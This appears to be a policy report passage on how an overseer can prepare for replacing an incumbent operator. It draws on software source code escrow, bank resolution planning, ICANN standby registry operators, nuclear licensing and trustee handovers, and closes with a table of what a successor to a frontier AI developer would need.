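Good records are no use to a successor that can't get them, and the incumbent often has the only complete set. Software buyers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Under an escrow agreement, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral third party, the escrow agent, who must give it to the customer if certain events occur.

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. A compiler translates it into object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to the recipe. Most customers receive only the object code, so they can keep using the software but can't correct a fault in it or adapt it to a new law.

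### What the supplier deposits, and how often

*Source code escrow*, a commentary by the law firm Fieldfisher, points out that escrow disputes rarely reach court, so a 2015 English case is unusually useful. FilmFlex streamed films for companies such as Virgin Media on a platform that Piksel had built and maintained. Their escrow agent was the British company NCC. The trial judge, Rose, set out the terms in detail.

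The FilmFlex contract required Piksel to deposit the code, a record of successive changes, and all the technical information that someone would need to use, reproduce, change and improve the software. *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004), a guide by the escrow company EscrowTech, recommends including build instructions, configuration settings, and any compilers and code libraries that the customer couldn't buy elsewhere. For commercial tools, a list of names and versions is enough, although a tool may disappear from the market before anyone needs it. If the supplier encrypts the deposit, the customer also needs the keys, and the agent should test them in advance.

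The Society for Computers and Law's *Investing in business continuity* (2000) adds the programmers' names and contact details. Including these takes little effort and gives a successor some chance of drawing on the programmers' tacit knowledge.

Suppliers then have to update the deposit as the software changes. Piksel had to do so after any material change and at least every three months. A source-code agreement published by ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, allows 30 days after each new release. For custom software still in development, Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software source code escrow agreements* gives 60 days as an example. A supplier with a strong bargaining position may agree to only one update a year, according to SCL.

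### What triggers release

NCC's standard agreement released the code if Piksel became insolvent, closed the relevant business, failed to maintain the software, or sold its rights to a company that did not take over the escrow agreement. These conditions all involve a supplier that has failed or left, so they do not cover a customer that wants to replace a working one.

The main contract between FilmFlex and Piksel had a much broader list of events that would release the source code. It also included termination by either side, a change in who controlled Piksel, and FilmFlex's appointment of another company to work on the platform. But when the parties signed NCC's form some months later, they did not make the two lists match.

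In November 2014 FilmFlex appointed another developer, Aditi, and asked for the code. Piksel refused, arguing that only the events listed in NCC's form could trigger a release. Rose ruled that Piksel had to instruct NCC to release the code, because terms the parties had chosen took precedence over pre-printed ones. But FilmFlex accepted that it could not demand the code from NCC directly. If a mandate allows an overseer to dismiss the operator, the escrow agreement itself should list dismissal as a release condition.

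Customers can also ask for earlier warning signs to trigger release of the code. SCL's examples include the loss of key engineers and a fall in the supplier's cash below a set amount. These triggers would let a successor start work while the supplier still existed, but suppliers have good reason to resist them.

### How the supplier can object

Under the usual procedure, the customer tells the agent that a release condition has occurred, and the agent notifies the supplier. The supplier then has a fixed time to object, often around two weeks. If it objects, the agent keeps the code until a court or arbitrator decides. Under the alternative, release on demand, the customer gets the code at once and the supplier has to sue to get it back.

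EscrowTech says that suppliers usually don't object to the release of their code, either because the customer is right or because the supplier has closed and nobody is left to object. But a dismissed operator would still have lawyers and a business to protect. Even though the FilmFlex case was expedited, it didn't go to trial until 17 February 2015, three months after FilmFlex appointed Aditi.

Courts hesitate to order release before a trial because they can't undo it. *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd* (Barling, 2014) describes an earlier hearing at which FilmFlex offered to let only Aditi see the code while the case continued. Piksel replied that Aditi was a competitor and could not "unlearn" what it saw. FilmFlex said Aditi needed about three weeks just to judge whether the code was a suitable base for a new feature, but Piksel thought a proper review would take much longer.

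A more recent dispute shows the trouble a badly chosen trigger can cause. Lewis Silkin's *Game developer and publisher battle over step in rights* (2026) describes a contract for the video game *Six Days in Fallujah*. If the developer missed a milestone and two resubmissions also failed, the publisher could take over development and receive all the source code. The publisher rejected all three versions, and the developer alleged that the publisher had planned the rejections to get the code.

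In August 2026 the High Court reportedly refused to give either side control before trial. The code had cost over $50 million to develop and the publisher had invested $2.6 million, so the judge saw a real risk of irreparable harm if the publisher had engineered the failure. The dispute concerned a direct right to take over, with no escrow agent, but an escrow agreement would have the same weakness if the party that wanted the code also decided whether the condition had occurred. An independent expert with a short deadline would judge that better.

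### What the recipient may do with the code

Having the code does not give the customer permission to use it. The agreement needs a licence that lets the customer modify and compile the code, and preferably lets it hire contractors and share costs with other affected customers. Escode, another escrow provider, says in *Please release my software escrow* that the usual licence covers only what the customer needs to keep the benefits it already had. The escrow agreement also ends when the code is released, so the customer has to negotiate any wider rights beforehand.

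The customer may still owe licence fees. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises listing maintenance fees separately in the original contract, so that the customer can stop paying for maintenance it no longer receives.

### What each level of verification can miss

An escrow agent that accepts a sealed package does not know what is in it. Customers can pay to have the contents checked. The law firm Pinsent Masons says these checks range from a basic inventory to a full compilation of the code. EscrowTech adds two more: watching the supplier prepare the deposit and testing the finished program.

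| Check | What the agent does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compares the files with a list, scans for viruses, and confirms that the files open and the keys work | Anything the list omits, or an old version of the code |
| Observation | Watches the supplier's staff assemble the deposit | Software on the supplier's machines that nobody thinks to copy |
| Rebuild | Compiles the code on a separate machine | Parts that the build downloads from outside, or differences from the version in use |
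| Run and compare | Installs the rebuilt program and tests it against the customer's version | Faults outside the test plan, problems under real traffic, and whether a newcomer could change the code |

The rebuild should count as successful only if it produces every expected file. *BuildBench* (2025) tested AI agents on compiling open-source software from a nearly empty system and checked the results against experts' lists of the files each project should produce. One agent, based on the older model GPT-4o, produced at least one expected file for 56.8% of projects but the full set for only 50.7%, so about one in nine of its apparent successes was incomplete. An agent that stops when the compiler produces something could likewise accept an incomplete build of a deposit.

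Even the last check in the table does not involve the recipient. As with engineering records, the hardest test is to have the successor's own programmers do a real task, such as fixing a fault, without the supplier's help.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

Insolvency is the best-known reason for releasing source code from escrow, but American bankruptcy law complicates the release. A bankruptcy trustee, who manages the bankrupt company's affairs, may reject contracts that both sides are still performing. In 1985 an appeals court let a bankrupt company reject its technology licence to Lubrizol, which lost the technology and kept only a claim for money against a company that had little.

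Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, a customer whose licence is rejected can treat the licence as ended or keep its rights to the intellectual property. If it keeps them, it must continue to pay royalties. The bankruptcy trustee must not interfere with any contractual right the customer has to get the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. The protection extends to agreements "supplementary" to the licence, so drafters often use that word to describe escrow agreements.

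Section 365(n) preserves the customer's rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy case began. However, Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009) notes that a supplier that has rejected the licence no longer has to perform it. The customer may get the code but should not expect corrections, updates or answers to its questions.

A release condition that depends on bankruptcy itself is less secure. Section 365(e) generally prevents anyone from ending or changing a contract, or a right under it, solely because the other party has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. A supplier could argue that this rule bars a clause releasing the code if the supplier files for bankruptcy. Raymond thought in 2007 that Congress probably intended the customer to win, but found no court decision that settled the point.

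He recommended conditions based on what the supplier does, such as failing to maintain the software or rejecting the licence. Morgan Lewis adds that when the supplier signs the agreement, it should grant the customer a right to use the code that the customer can exercise only after a release condition occurs. A promise to grant that right later may not count as a right that existed before the bankruptcy.

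Even with these precautions, the customer may have no claim to the code if the bankruptcy trustee keeps the contract and maintains the software properly. A bankruptcy filing also automatically halts most attempts to take the bankrupt company's property. In a case that predates section 365(n), a customer ended its contract after its supplier filed for bankruptcy. The court held that the customer should have asked permission first, even if it had a valid reason, and awarded punitive damages. EscrowTech therefore advises that the agent, not the supplier, should own the physical copy of the deposit.

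### How old the deposit will be

If the supplier updates the deposit every *T* days and release comes at a random moment, the deposit's age at release is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T* days, and averages *T*/2. The table compares a deposit every 90 days, roughly Piksel's minimum, with a daily one, assuming the supplier's programmers make 20 changes a day.

| | Every 90 days | Every day |
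|---|---|---|
| Average age at release | 45 days | Half a day |
| Greatest age | 90 days | 1 day |
| Changes missing, on average | 900 | 10 |
| Average age if the supplier skipped the last two deposits | 225 days | 2.5 days |

With the 90-day schedule, there is a two-in-three chance that the deposit is more than 30 days old. This matters a great deal for a service that its developers change every day, because the missing changes may include security fixes, but little for a product that rarely changes, provided the deposit matches the version the customer has installed.

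The last row is probably closer to real life, since release does not come at random. A supplier running out of money may stop making deposits long before it closes, and one that expects dismissal may stop deliberately. If deposits are due daily, the agent can report a missed one the next day, whereas a supplier on the 90-day schedule could stop work on the deposit for almost three months before missing a deadline. A dispute adds more delay. If the supplier makes no new deposits during a three-month court case, a deposit that was 45 days old at the start will be about four and a half months old at the end.

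Frequent deposits are also harder to verify. If the agent runs a full test only once a quarter, the newest copy known to work will still be 45 days old on average. The agent could rebuild every daily deposit automatically and run the full test each quarter. It should also keep earlier versions, in case the latest one is broken.

### How often deposits fail

The most striking figures come from Iron Mountain, which sold verification. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and that 92% needed more input from programmers. Its *Escrow verification services FAQ* puts the share of incomplete deposits at over 76%, and adds that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions.

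Iron Mountain had an obvious interest in reporting high numbers. The FAQ figure also covers only deposits sent for analysis, and "incomplete" could mean anything from one missing setting to half the program. The 92% is still worrying because a customer that needs the code may no longer be able to ask the programmers.

Escrow deposits are secret, so outside researchers can't easily sample them, but they have tried to build large numbers of open-source projects. *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability* (2017) tried to build more than 7,000 projects automatically, and over 38% failed. The most common cause was missing or broken dependencies, the other software a project relies on. Larger, older and less recently updated projects failed more often. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites a study of about 220,000 past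 versions of 100 projects, in which a median of 30% would not compile.

These numbers are only a rough guide to escrow. A human programmer might have fixed many of the failures, and a good deposit includes instructions that open-source projects may lack. But open-source projects mostly rely on components that anyone can download, while a commercial deposit may need private ones.

AI has made the repair work easier. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes an AI agent that finds the dependencies and compiles the code by itself, succeeding around 80% of the time across nine programming languages. Such an agent could build software from a deposit with poor instructions, and an escrow agent could use one to check every deposit cheaply. The AI can't retrieve a private component that the supplier never deposited, although it might be able to write a substitute.

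There is little evidence about how releases work in practice because few have happened. Pinsent Masons estimated that NCC made about 125 in 2009, up from perhaps 50 the year before. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) argued that escrow may not be necessary because releases are so rare, and added that software is often short-lived and that agents accept little liability. Rarity is a weak objection when the loss would be severe, since people also insure against unlikely fires. But it does mean that few customers have found out whether their deposits work.

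ASIS International's *With it you get escrow* (2005) reports that a company called Trans World paid for thorough verification of its custom software, and that the developer later went out of business. The deposit contained everything Trans World needed to recreate the software. One success reported in a trade magazine shows that a verified deposit can work, but it isn't enough to estimate how often escrow works. According to the same article, escrow and verification typically cost just under 5% of the cost of the code.

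### When a complete deposit is not enough

Suppliers often build their products partly from other companies' software, which they may have no right to deposit. EscrowTech gives the example of a word processor that includes another company's spell checker. The customer may be able to deal directly with the spell checker's maker or find a replacement. The customer is safer requiring the supplier to obtain deposit rights from its own suppliers at the start and to list every component for which it could not get them.

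Hosted services are a bigger problem because the supplier runs the software on its own machines and the customer only connects to it. Morgan Lewis points out that the customer may not even have the object code. Vaquill's *Source code escrow*, a contract-software vendor's guide, warns that when many customers share one system, the code may not run without the supplier's live environment, including its databases, passwords, network settings and cloud accounts. Separate data deposits, like those internet registries make, can fill part of the gap, but somebody still has to assemble a working service.

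The recipient may also have nobody who can use the code. Morgan Lewis suggests that customers without the necessary expertise consider whether escrow is worth negotiating. EscrowTech is more optimistic and proposes hiring the supplier's former programmers, who may need work if the supplier fails. That is less likely to work when the supplier has been dismissed, because it may still employ them.

The escrow agent can also fail or change. Some agreements let the agent cancel the escrow if the supplier stops paying the fees, so SCL advises customers to secure the right to pay the fees themselves. In 2021 NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, which left customers of both companies with the same agent. An overseer that wanted two independent copies of a deposit would have to check who owned each agent.

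### Which levels of takeover escrow serves

Source code helps little with the first level of takeover, which is holding the system safely or shutting it down. That requires passwords, control of the machines and instructions for stopping them safely. An escrow agent can hold these too, but the supplier would have to update the deposit whenever it changed a password.

Escrow is most useful at the second level for software that runs on the customer's own computers, because the customer already operates the software and needs the code only to repair it. For a hosted service, escrow supports the second level only if the deposit covers the whole environment and the successor has started the service from it at least once. A deposit of AI weights would have the same limitation, because the weights can't run without other software and hardware.

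At the third level, escrow provides a starting point for further development, if the licence allows it. FilmFlex wanted the code so that it could let Virgin Media's customers buy films as well as rent them. But its parent company's chief information officer said they would review the code before deciding whether to build on it or write a new platform.

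## How regulators make readiness for a takeover a condition and test it

Escrow depends on a contract, which a supplier with enough bargaining power can refuse to sign. If the supplier breaks the contract, the customer usually has to sue. Regulators can make readiness for a takeover a condition of staying in business, test it while the incumbent is still healthy, and penalise an incumbent that fails. Banks, internet registries and nuclear operators work under such rules. Trustees owe comparable duties to their successors, and courts enforce them.

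### Bank resolution plans

When a bank fails, its customers still need their accounts and payments to work, so the authorities try to sell the bank or wind it up without interrupting those services. This process is called resolution. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, takes charge of the failed bank, and since 2012 it has required large banks to prepare resolution plans. The largest banking groups must also write "living wills" under a separate law, the Dodd-Frank Act, to show how the whole group could go through bankruptcy without relying on public money.

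The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) sets out what the plans banks file with the agency must contain, and much of the list would suit any industry. A bank must identify its key staff, its main computer systems and the people needed to run them. It must list important software that it neither owns nor licenses directly, and explain how to keep access to it after the bank fails. It must also identify who would handle communications in a crisis and any legal obstacles to transferring its foreign branches. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets must also propose a strategy for handling their own failure.

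The FDIC then judges whether the plan is credible. A plan can fail if its strategy would not give depositors timely access to their insured money, or if it relies on capabilities that nobody can observe and verify. The FDIC may also ask the bank to demonstrate a capability, sometimes at short notice. For example, it may ask the bank to set up a virtual data room, an online collection of documents that possible buyers study before they bid for a failed bank.

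Reviewers grade the faults they find. A "material weakness" makes the plan not credible, and the bank normally has 90 days to correct it. A "significant finding" can wait for the next plan, but may become a material weakness if the bank has not dealt with it by then. Reviewers of living wills make a similar distinction, which GAO describes as between a deficiency, a weakness that could undermine a plan's feasibility, and a shortcoming, which is less severe.

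Wells Fargo found out what happens when a bank leaves a deficiency uncorrected. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the living wills of five large banks and gave them until October to fix the problems. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) reports that four of them succeeded, while Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies. The other two concerned its structure of legal entities and the services that its units shared. The penalties were to grow in steps:

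| When | What the regulators did or could do |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank companies |
| After a second failed correction, due in March 2017 | Cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level |
| After two years without a remedy | Require it to sell certain assets or operations |

Wells Fargo corrected the plan, and the Federal Reserve (2017) announced the end of the restrictions in April, just over four months after imposing them. Unlike closing the bank, the restrictions were a penalty that regulators could use immediately without harming depositors. But Wells Fargo stayed in business, so nobody learned whether the corrected plan would have worked.

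### What the bank failures of 2023 showed

Three American banks with more than $100 billion each in assets failed in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic had filed resolution plans a few months earlier, but the FDIC had not finished reviewing them. Signature Bank's first plan was due in June, three months after it failed. The FDIC was probably responsible for some of the delay, because it had suspended filings in 2018 while it reconsidered its rule, and the new round began only in December 2022.

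The failures are therefore a poor test of whether a carefully reviewed plan helps, but they are better evidence of how the speed of a bank's failure affects its takeover. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed within two days of each other, too suddenly for the FDIC to look for buyers first, and the FDIC says it lacked important information for selling them. It put both into bridge banks, temporary banks that it runs until it finds a buyer. First Republic declined over several weeks, which gave the FDIC time to market and sell it without a bridge bank.

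In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, compared the bridge banks to a "melting ice cube" because they kept losing deposits and value after the takeover. He reported that in the three failures the FDIC took on $273 billion of borrowing from the Federal Reserve, and that the penalty rate alone cost the deposit insurance fund about $1 billion. He argued that planning should aim at selling the bank over a weekend, with a short period under FDIC control as the fallback.

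Hill also preferred tests to written plans. He argued that the ability to produce an accurate list of key employees on the day the bank fails is more useful than a list in a plan. Whoever has to carry out the takeover needs testing too. The FDIC's own tools had been too slow. Staff often needed days to work out which bid would cost the insurance fund least, and a new model now does it in hours.

Some obstacles come from outside both the bank and the authority that takes it over. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, one option was a bail-in, which makes a bank's bondholders absorb its losses. Hill cites an international review which found that a bail-in could have faced legal challenges under American securities law because some bondholders were in the United States. The authorities chose another solution, so no court ruled on the question.

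The American rules may soon become much lighter. In June 2026 the FDIC (2026) proposed to stop asking banks for hypothetical strategies and to stop ruling on whether plans are credible. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) calculates that the proposal would remove more than half of the required content. A higher size threshold would also exempt some banks. According to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions*, the FDIC has already waived the filings due in October 2026 and in 2027. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, dismissed resolution planning as a "compliance exercise" in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026). He wants the FDIC to rebuild its own ability to carry out a takeover instead.

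RegAlert's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) describes a companion proposal to cut the insurance rate by up to one basis point (0.01%) for large banks that take part in data-room tests and give the FDIC access to certain data. A bank that pays the rate on $200 billion would save up to $20 million a year. That may persuade a well-run bank, but a bank with disorderly records would have to spend more to qualify and could decline, even though it is the one the FDIC most needs to test. A mandate could reward extra preparation, but the minimum has to be compulsory.

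The Bank of England still formally assesses major British banks, including whether each would have enough money in a resolution and could continue its business through one. According to the Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment and disclosures*, banks publish a summary of their preparations and the Bank publishes its own view of them. The Bank can also direct a bank to remove obstacles to its resolution. Of the eight banks covered in the 2024 round, only Standard Chartered received a "shortcoming", according to MNI's *BoE Resolvability* (2024).

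The Bank then delayed the next round by a year, partly to prepare for "further, deeper testing" (Bank of England, *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks*, 2024). Banks had to report by 2 October 2026. RegAlert's *Letter on firms' preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (2026) lists targeted tests of their bail-in data, restructuring plans and continued access to payment and settlement systems, with findings due by June 2027. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes letter to CFOs on firms' preparations* (2026) explains that the Bank will also draw on the banks' own checks. That saves effort, but the Bank could miss the same problems a bank missed if it doesn't run its own test.

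A review that finds no faults is hard for outsiders to interpret. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that it and the FDIC found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banking groups and 56 foreign ones. Ten years earlier they had rejected five American plans at the same time. The plans may have improved a great deal or the reviewers may have become easier to satisfy, and the number of faults found doesn't show which.

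### Standby operators for internet domains

Every internet ending, such as .com, has a registry, a company that keeps the master list of names with that ending. If the registry stops working, the websites and email addresses on its list eventually stop working too. For most endings that don't belong to a country, the registry works under a contract with ICANN, which measures whether it is doing its job.

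ICANN (2017) lists five critical functions that a registry must keep going: answering requests to look up a name, letting retailers register names, publishing a directory of who holds them (traditionally called Whois), depositing its data in escrow, and signing its records so that computers can detect forgeries. ICANN has contracts with three standby operators that can take over these functions, Nominet in Britain, CNNIC in China and CIRA in Canada. Each registry provides a financial guarantee, which pays the standby operator if the registry goes out of business.

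The test measures how long a registry's directory is down, so nobody has to judge whether a plan is credible, and the registry has little room to argue about the result. According to the trade news site Domain Incite, the directory may be down without warning for at most 864 minutes a month, or about 14 hours. If it is down for more than 24 hours in a week, ICANN may call in a standby operator and can later end the registry's contract.

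ICANN has used the standby operators for seven endings, all of which went to Nominet:

| Ending | Takeover | Names registered |
|---|---|---|
| .wed | December 2017 | 39 |
| .desi | October 2023 | About 1,700 |
| .nowruz | July 2024 | About a dozen |
| .pars, .shia, .tci and a Persian-script ending | July 2024 | None |

The .wed registry had tried to sell names to engaged couples for $50 a year, with a renewal fee of $30,000 after the second year. By late 2017 it had few customers and its contract with its technical supplier had expired. Several people involved told Domain Incite that somebody switched off the directory on purpose, because that would trigger the takeover and do less harm than letting the websites fail. The registry apparently used a rule meant to detect failing registries as a way to get help.

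The registry fought the end of its contract through mediation and arbitration, so ICANN could not terminate it until October 2020. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) announced a search for a permanent successor, but in July 2024 Domain Incite reported that the search had not produced one. Nominet had kept the existing names working all that time, but essentially frozen. A mandate that provides for a standby operator should therefore set a date by which the overseer must appoint a permanent one.

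The .nowruz takeover went more smoothly, although the registry had been neglecting its duties for months. Domain Incite's *Five gTLDs at risk as registry goes AWOL* reports that it was also failing to provide data escrow. Nominet says this was the first takeover to keep the security signatures intact, so one of the five critical functions had evidently suffered in the earlier ones. Nominet credits close cooperation with the outgoing technical provider. But that provider was a contractor whose client had let it down, so it had no reason to obstruct Nominet, whereas a dismissed incumbent might.

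ICANN has been more patient with a larger registry. The Russian company behind .gdn, which had about 11,000 names, exceeded the downtime limits for its directory service in 2018, in 2019 and twice in the spring of 2021. ICANN sent a breach notice in 2021 but did not call in a standby operator, which may have been sensible because the company had restored the service within days. As a result, though, Nominet has practised only on very small registries, and nobody knows how well an emergency takeover of one with millions of names would go. CIRA moved Canada's .ca to a new technical platform with eight hours of downtime, but this was a planned move of its own service.

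When the Korean company Doosan gave up its domain ending, .doosan, ICANN also kept it to simulate an emergency transfer, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*. Doosan had never really used the ending, so the exercise was harmless, but it could not reveal problems that appear only with real customers.

### Conditions in a nuclear licence

A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. The last, set out in ONR's *LC 36*, requires the operator to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for safety. The operator must also control any change to its organisation that could affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt such a change. The Convention on Nuclear Safety places a similar duty on states rather than on operators.

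The operator shows that it complies by keeping a nuclear baseline, which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes as a demonstration that its structure, staffing and competences are sufficient. Inspectors can then compare any proposed change with this baseline. For example, an operator that wants to cut a team of maintenance engineers from twelve to nine has to show beforehand that nine can do all the safety work, including when two are ill and one is on a course. By contrast, NASA offered staff payments to leave in 2025 and looked for the resulting gaps afterwards.

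The baseline also covers the operator's ability to supervise contractors. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* deals with what the British industry calls an intelligent customer, a company that knows enough about the work it buys to specify it and judge the result. An operator that had contracted out all its engineering might not meet this standard, even if it had run smoothly for years.

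Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence. ONR could ultimately revoke the licence, but the fuel would still need cooling, so the power to halt a reorganisation is probably more useful day to day. That power covers only changes the operator decides to make, and ONR cannot order an engineer to stay.

A company cannot transfer a British nuclear site licence, so a new operator must obtain its own. It must show that it has the people and the money before it takes charge, and ONR's guides on staffing and organisational change apply to prospective and existing licensees alike. In the United States, a reactor licence can change hands only with the NRC's written consent, and the NRC examines the new owner's technical and financial qualifications.

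A buyer can usually satisfy these checks by taking on the site's existing staff. That is reasonable for a friendly sale but would fail if the outgoing company kept its people. The checks also begin only when a new operator has come forward, and neither country's licensing rules require the incumbent to ensure that there is one.

It is hard to measure how well Licence Condition 36 works, because its successes are mostly staff cuts that operators modified or never proposed. A fair test would compare similar sites with and without the condition, but every licensed site in Britain has it.

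### What an outgoing trustee owes its successor

In ordinary trust law, a trustee holds property for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. Most American states have based their trust law on a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000). Section 810 requires a trustee to keep adequate records and to keep the trust's property separate from the trustee's own. The trustee must also ensure, where feasible, that an outside party's records show that the property belongs to the trust. If a bank lists an account under the trust's name, for example, a successor can prove that the trust owns it without the old trustee's help.

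Section 707 covers the handover. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Delivery of property by former trustee*, requires a trustee who has resigned or been removed to deliver the property "expeditiously". Until then the trustee keeps its duties and the powers it needs to protect the property, unless another trustee remains in office or a court orders otherwise, so someone is always responsible for the property. A removed trustee could therefore mend the roof of a house that the trust owns, and would be liable if it let the rain in, but could not redevelop the site. The outgoing trustee drops back to the first level of takeover, where it holds things safely.

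Several states have added to this section, which suggests where handovers go wrong:

- West Virginia gives the new trustee title as soon as it accepts the post, so the old one cannot delay matters by refusing to sign.
- The North Carolina General Assembly's *Delivery of property by former trustee* requires the former trustee to sign any reasonable document acknowledging the transfer.
- Oregon lets the successor or a court demand a report, and the trust pays for it, according to PocketLaw's *UTC 707. Delivery of property by former trustee; report*.
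- Florida allows the former trustee to hold back a reasonable reserve for debts, expenses and taxes, as PTM Legal's *Fla. Stat. § 736.0707 Commentary to Florida Trust Code* explains.

Florida's rule is fair to a trustee who would otherwise have to pay the trust's bills personally. It would be dangerous where the successor needs all of the property, since a former operator could call almost anything a reserve.

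Trust law has no advance test of a handover. Trustees report to beneficiaries, usually once a year, and a court looks more closely if somebody complains. The court can then order the trustee to produce accounts, reduce its pay, make it repay losses, suspend or remove it, or appoint someone else to take possession of the property. The model code also requires a successor to take reasonable steps to make the former trustee deliver the trust property, and to put right any breach it knows the former trustee committed. A successor that accepts a bad handover without complaint may itself be liable, so it has a strong reason to check what it receives.

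These rules work best for money, shares and land, which a new trustee can hold as soon as it is named in the records. They do not require anyone to pass on a skill. If the trust owns a factory, the new trustee gets the shares and depends on the managers to keep the factory running.

### Four ways to prove readiness

The bank and domain regimes rely on quite different kinds of proof. The table arranges the main ones from cheapest to most expensive.

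| Test | What happens | What it costs | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reviewers read the plan and check it against the rules | The time of the people who write and read it | A plan that is out of date, or that nobody could carry out |
| Tabletop exercise | Managers talk through an imagined failure and say what they would do | A day or two of senior people's time, plus preparation | Expired passwords, broken systems and skills that nobody had to use |
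| Rebuild by outsiders | People from another organisation recreate the system, or do a real task, from the records | Weeks of skilled work, separate equipment and the risk of leaking secrets | Problems that appear only with real users and heavy demand |
| Timed live handover | The successor runs the real service against the clock | The most money, and possibly an interruption or an accident | How things would go in a crisis, or with a hostile incumbent |

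Document reviews are worth doing first because they find gaps quickly. An inspector can see within an hour that a plan names no supplier for a critical part. But reviews are not enough, because a bank can write an excellent description of a data room it has never tried to fill.

Hill says that American and British regulators have held exercises and structured discussions about the failure of clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades and operate across several countries. A tabletop exercise is good at revealing confusion over who decides. The NNSA managers who could not settle the dispute over the Fogbank plant might have learned from one that none of them had the authority to settle it. But a tabletop exercise will not reveal that a backup is corrupt, because a participant can say "we restore the control system from backup" and move on.

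Testers would find that out from a rebuild. If they record every question, they would also learn how much the successor relies on asking the incumbent. Outsiders have to see the incumbent's secrets to do this work, so when the technology is dangerous, they need vetting and a secure place to work. That limits how many people an overseer can use, and anyone it uses again will find the second test easier than a newcomer would.

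A live handover is the test closest to a real takeover. At the waterworks, the new company could run the plant for a week in June while the old staff stayed at home, on call. The town would need a rule for ending the test, such as chlorine falling below a set level, and someone other than the old company would have to apply it, because the old company could otherwise stop the test whenever its rival was doing well. Even if the week in June went perfectly, the town would learn little about how the new company would handle the river after a November storm. It would have to test that on a simulator or choose different dates. For some tasks at a nuclear plant, a live handover to a newcomer would be reckless, so a simulator is the better choice.

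The time limit for a takeover should depend on how soon delay would cause serious harm. The FDIC may have a weekend before a failed bank loses much of its value, while the waterworks has nine days of chlorine. If customers can manage without a service for two days and the successor needs three weeks to get it running, the successor has failed the test, however well the service runs afterwards.

Passing a few live tests does not prove that a takeover is reliable. If one takeover in three would fail, an operator still has about a 30% chance of passing three tests in a row ((2/3)³). The tests are useful mainly for the faults they reveal, so a test programme that never finds any is probably too easy.

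### Why the incumbent should not mark its own test

An incumbent benefits from being hard to replace, so it has an interest in passing the readiness test on paper while remaining indispensable. Its managers can say in the annual report that a successor could take over, but warn that a successor would not cope when the overseer seriously considers dismissing them. The overseer has no evidence against either claim unless someone other than the incumbent has run a test.

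Self-assessment can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. An incumbent that designs its own exercise can choose a quiet month, the best-documented system and the successor's most experienced engineer. It can also avoid exercises altogether. The FDIC's 2024 rule required banks to describe any exercises they had run to test their plans but did not require them to run any, so a bank that had run none had no bad results to report.

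The overseer still needs what the incumbent knows, because the incumbent's staff are the most likely to know which parts of the system a newcomer would be unable to handle. They will keep quiet about those parts if every admission brings a penalty. A better rule is to let the incumbent report a weakness without punishment if it also gives a date for fixing it, and to punish it heavily for hiding a known weakness. An independent tester can then compare the weaknesses the incumbent reported with those the tests find.

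The tester should answer to the overseer, even if the incumbent pays for the test through a fee. The tester should choose the task, the date and the participants, and give little notice.

The successor also has a stake in the test result. A rival that wants the contract has reason to exaggerate its readiness, and a standby operator paid to be ready has reason to overlook signs that it isn't. The overseer may be lenient too, because a failed test obliges it to act against an organisation it still depends on. Publishing the results makes leniency harder. British banks receive a public verdict, whereas the FDIC has kept feedback on its own plans confidential, partly because the feedback letters may reveal sensitive supervisory information. For a dangerous technology, the overseer could publish which levels of takeover the successor passed and when, and keep the details of each weakness secret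 until it is fixed.

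## What a successor to a frontier AI developer would need

An overseer needs a list of what a successor would have to receive before it can test whether anyone could take over from a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models). The table shows the main items and what each would have to include at each level of takeover.

| Item | To hold the model safely or switch it off | To keep it in service | To develop the next one |
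|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The location of every copy | A working copy | Earlier versions, and copies saved during training |
| Access keys | Control of the machines and storage | Control of customers' accounts | Control of the training machines |
| Serving code, which runs the model for users | Instructions for stopping it | All of it | A starting point |
| Safety filters, which block dangerous requests | Current settings | Working filters, and people to update them | The methods and examples behind them |
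| Monitoring logs | Signs of theft or misuse | Recent attacks and faults | Evidence of what to improve |
| Incident history | Known ways around the controls | Past faults and their remedies | Failed experiments as well as accidents |
| Evaluation suites, which are sets of tests | Little | Tests that an update has not changed the model's behaviour | Tests of whether a new model is better and safe to release |
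| Training code and data | Secure storage | Little, until the model needs retraining | All of it, with the right to use it |
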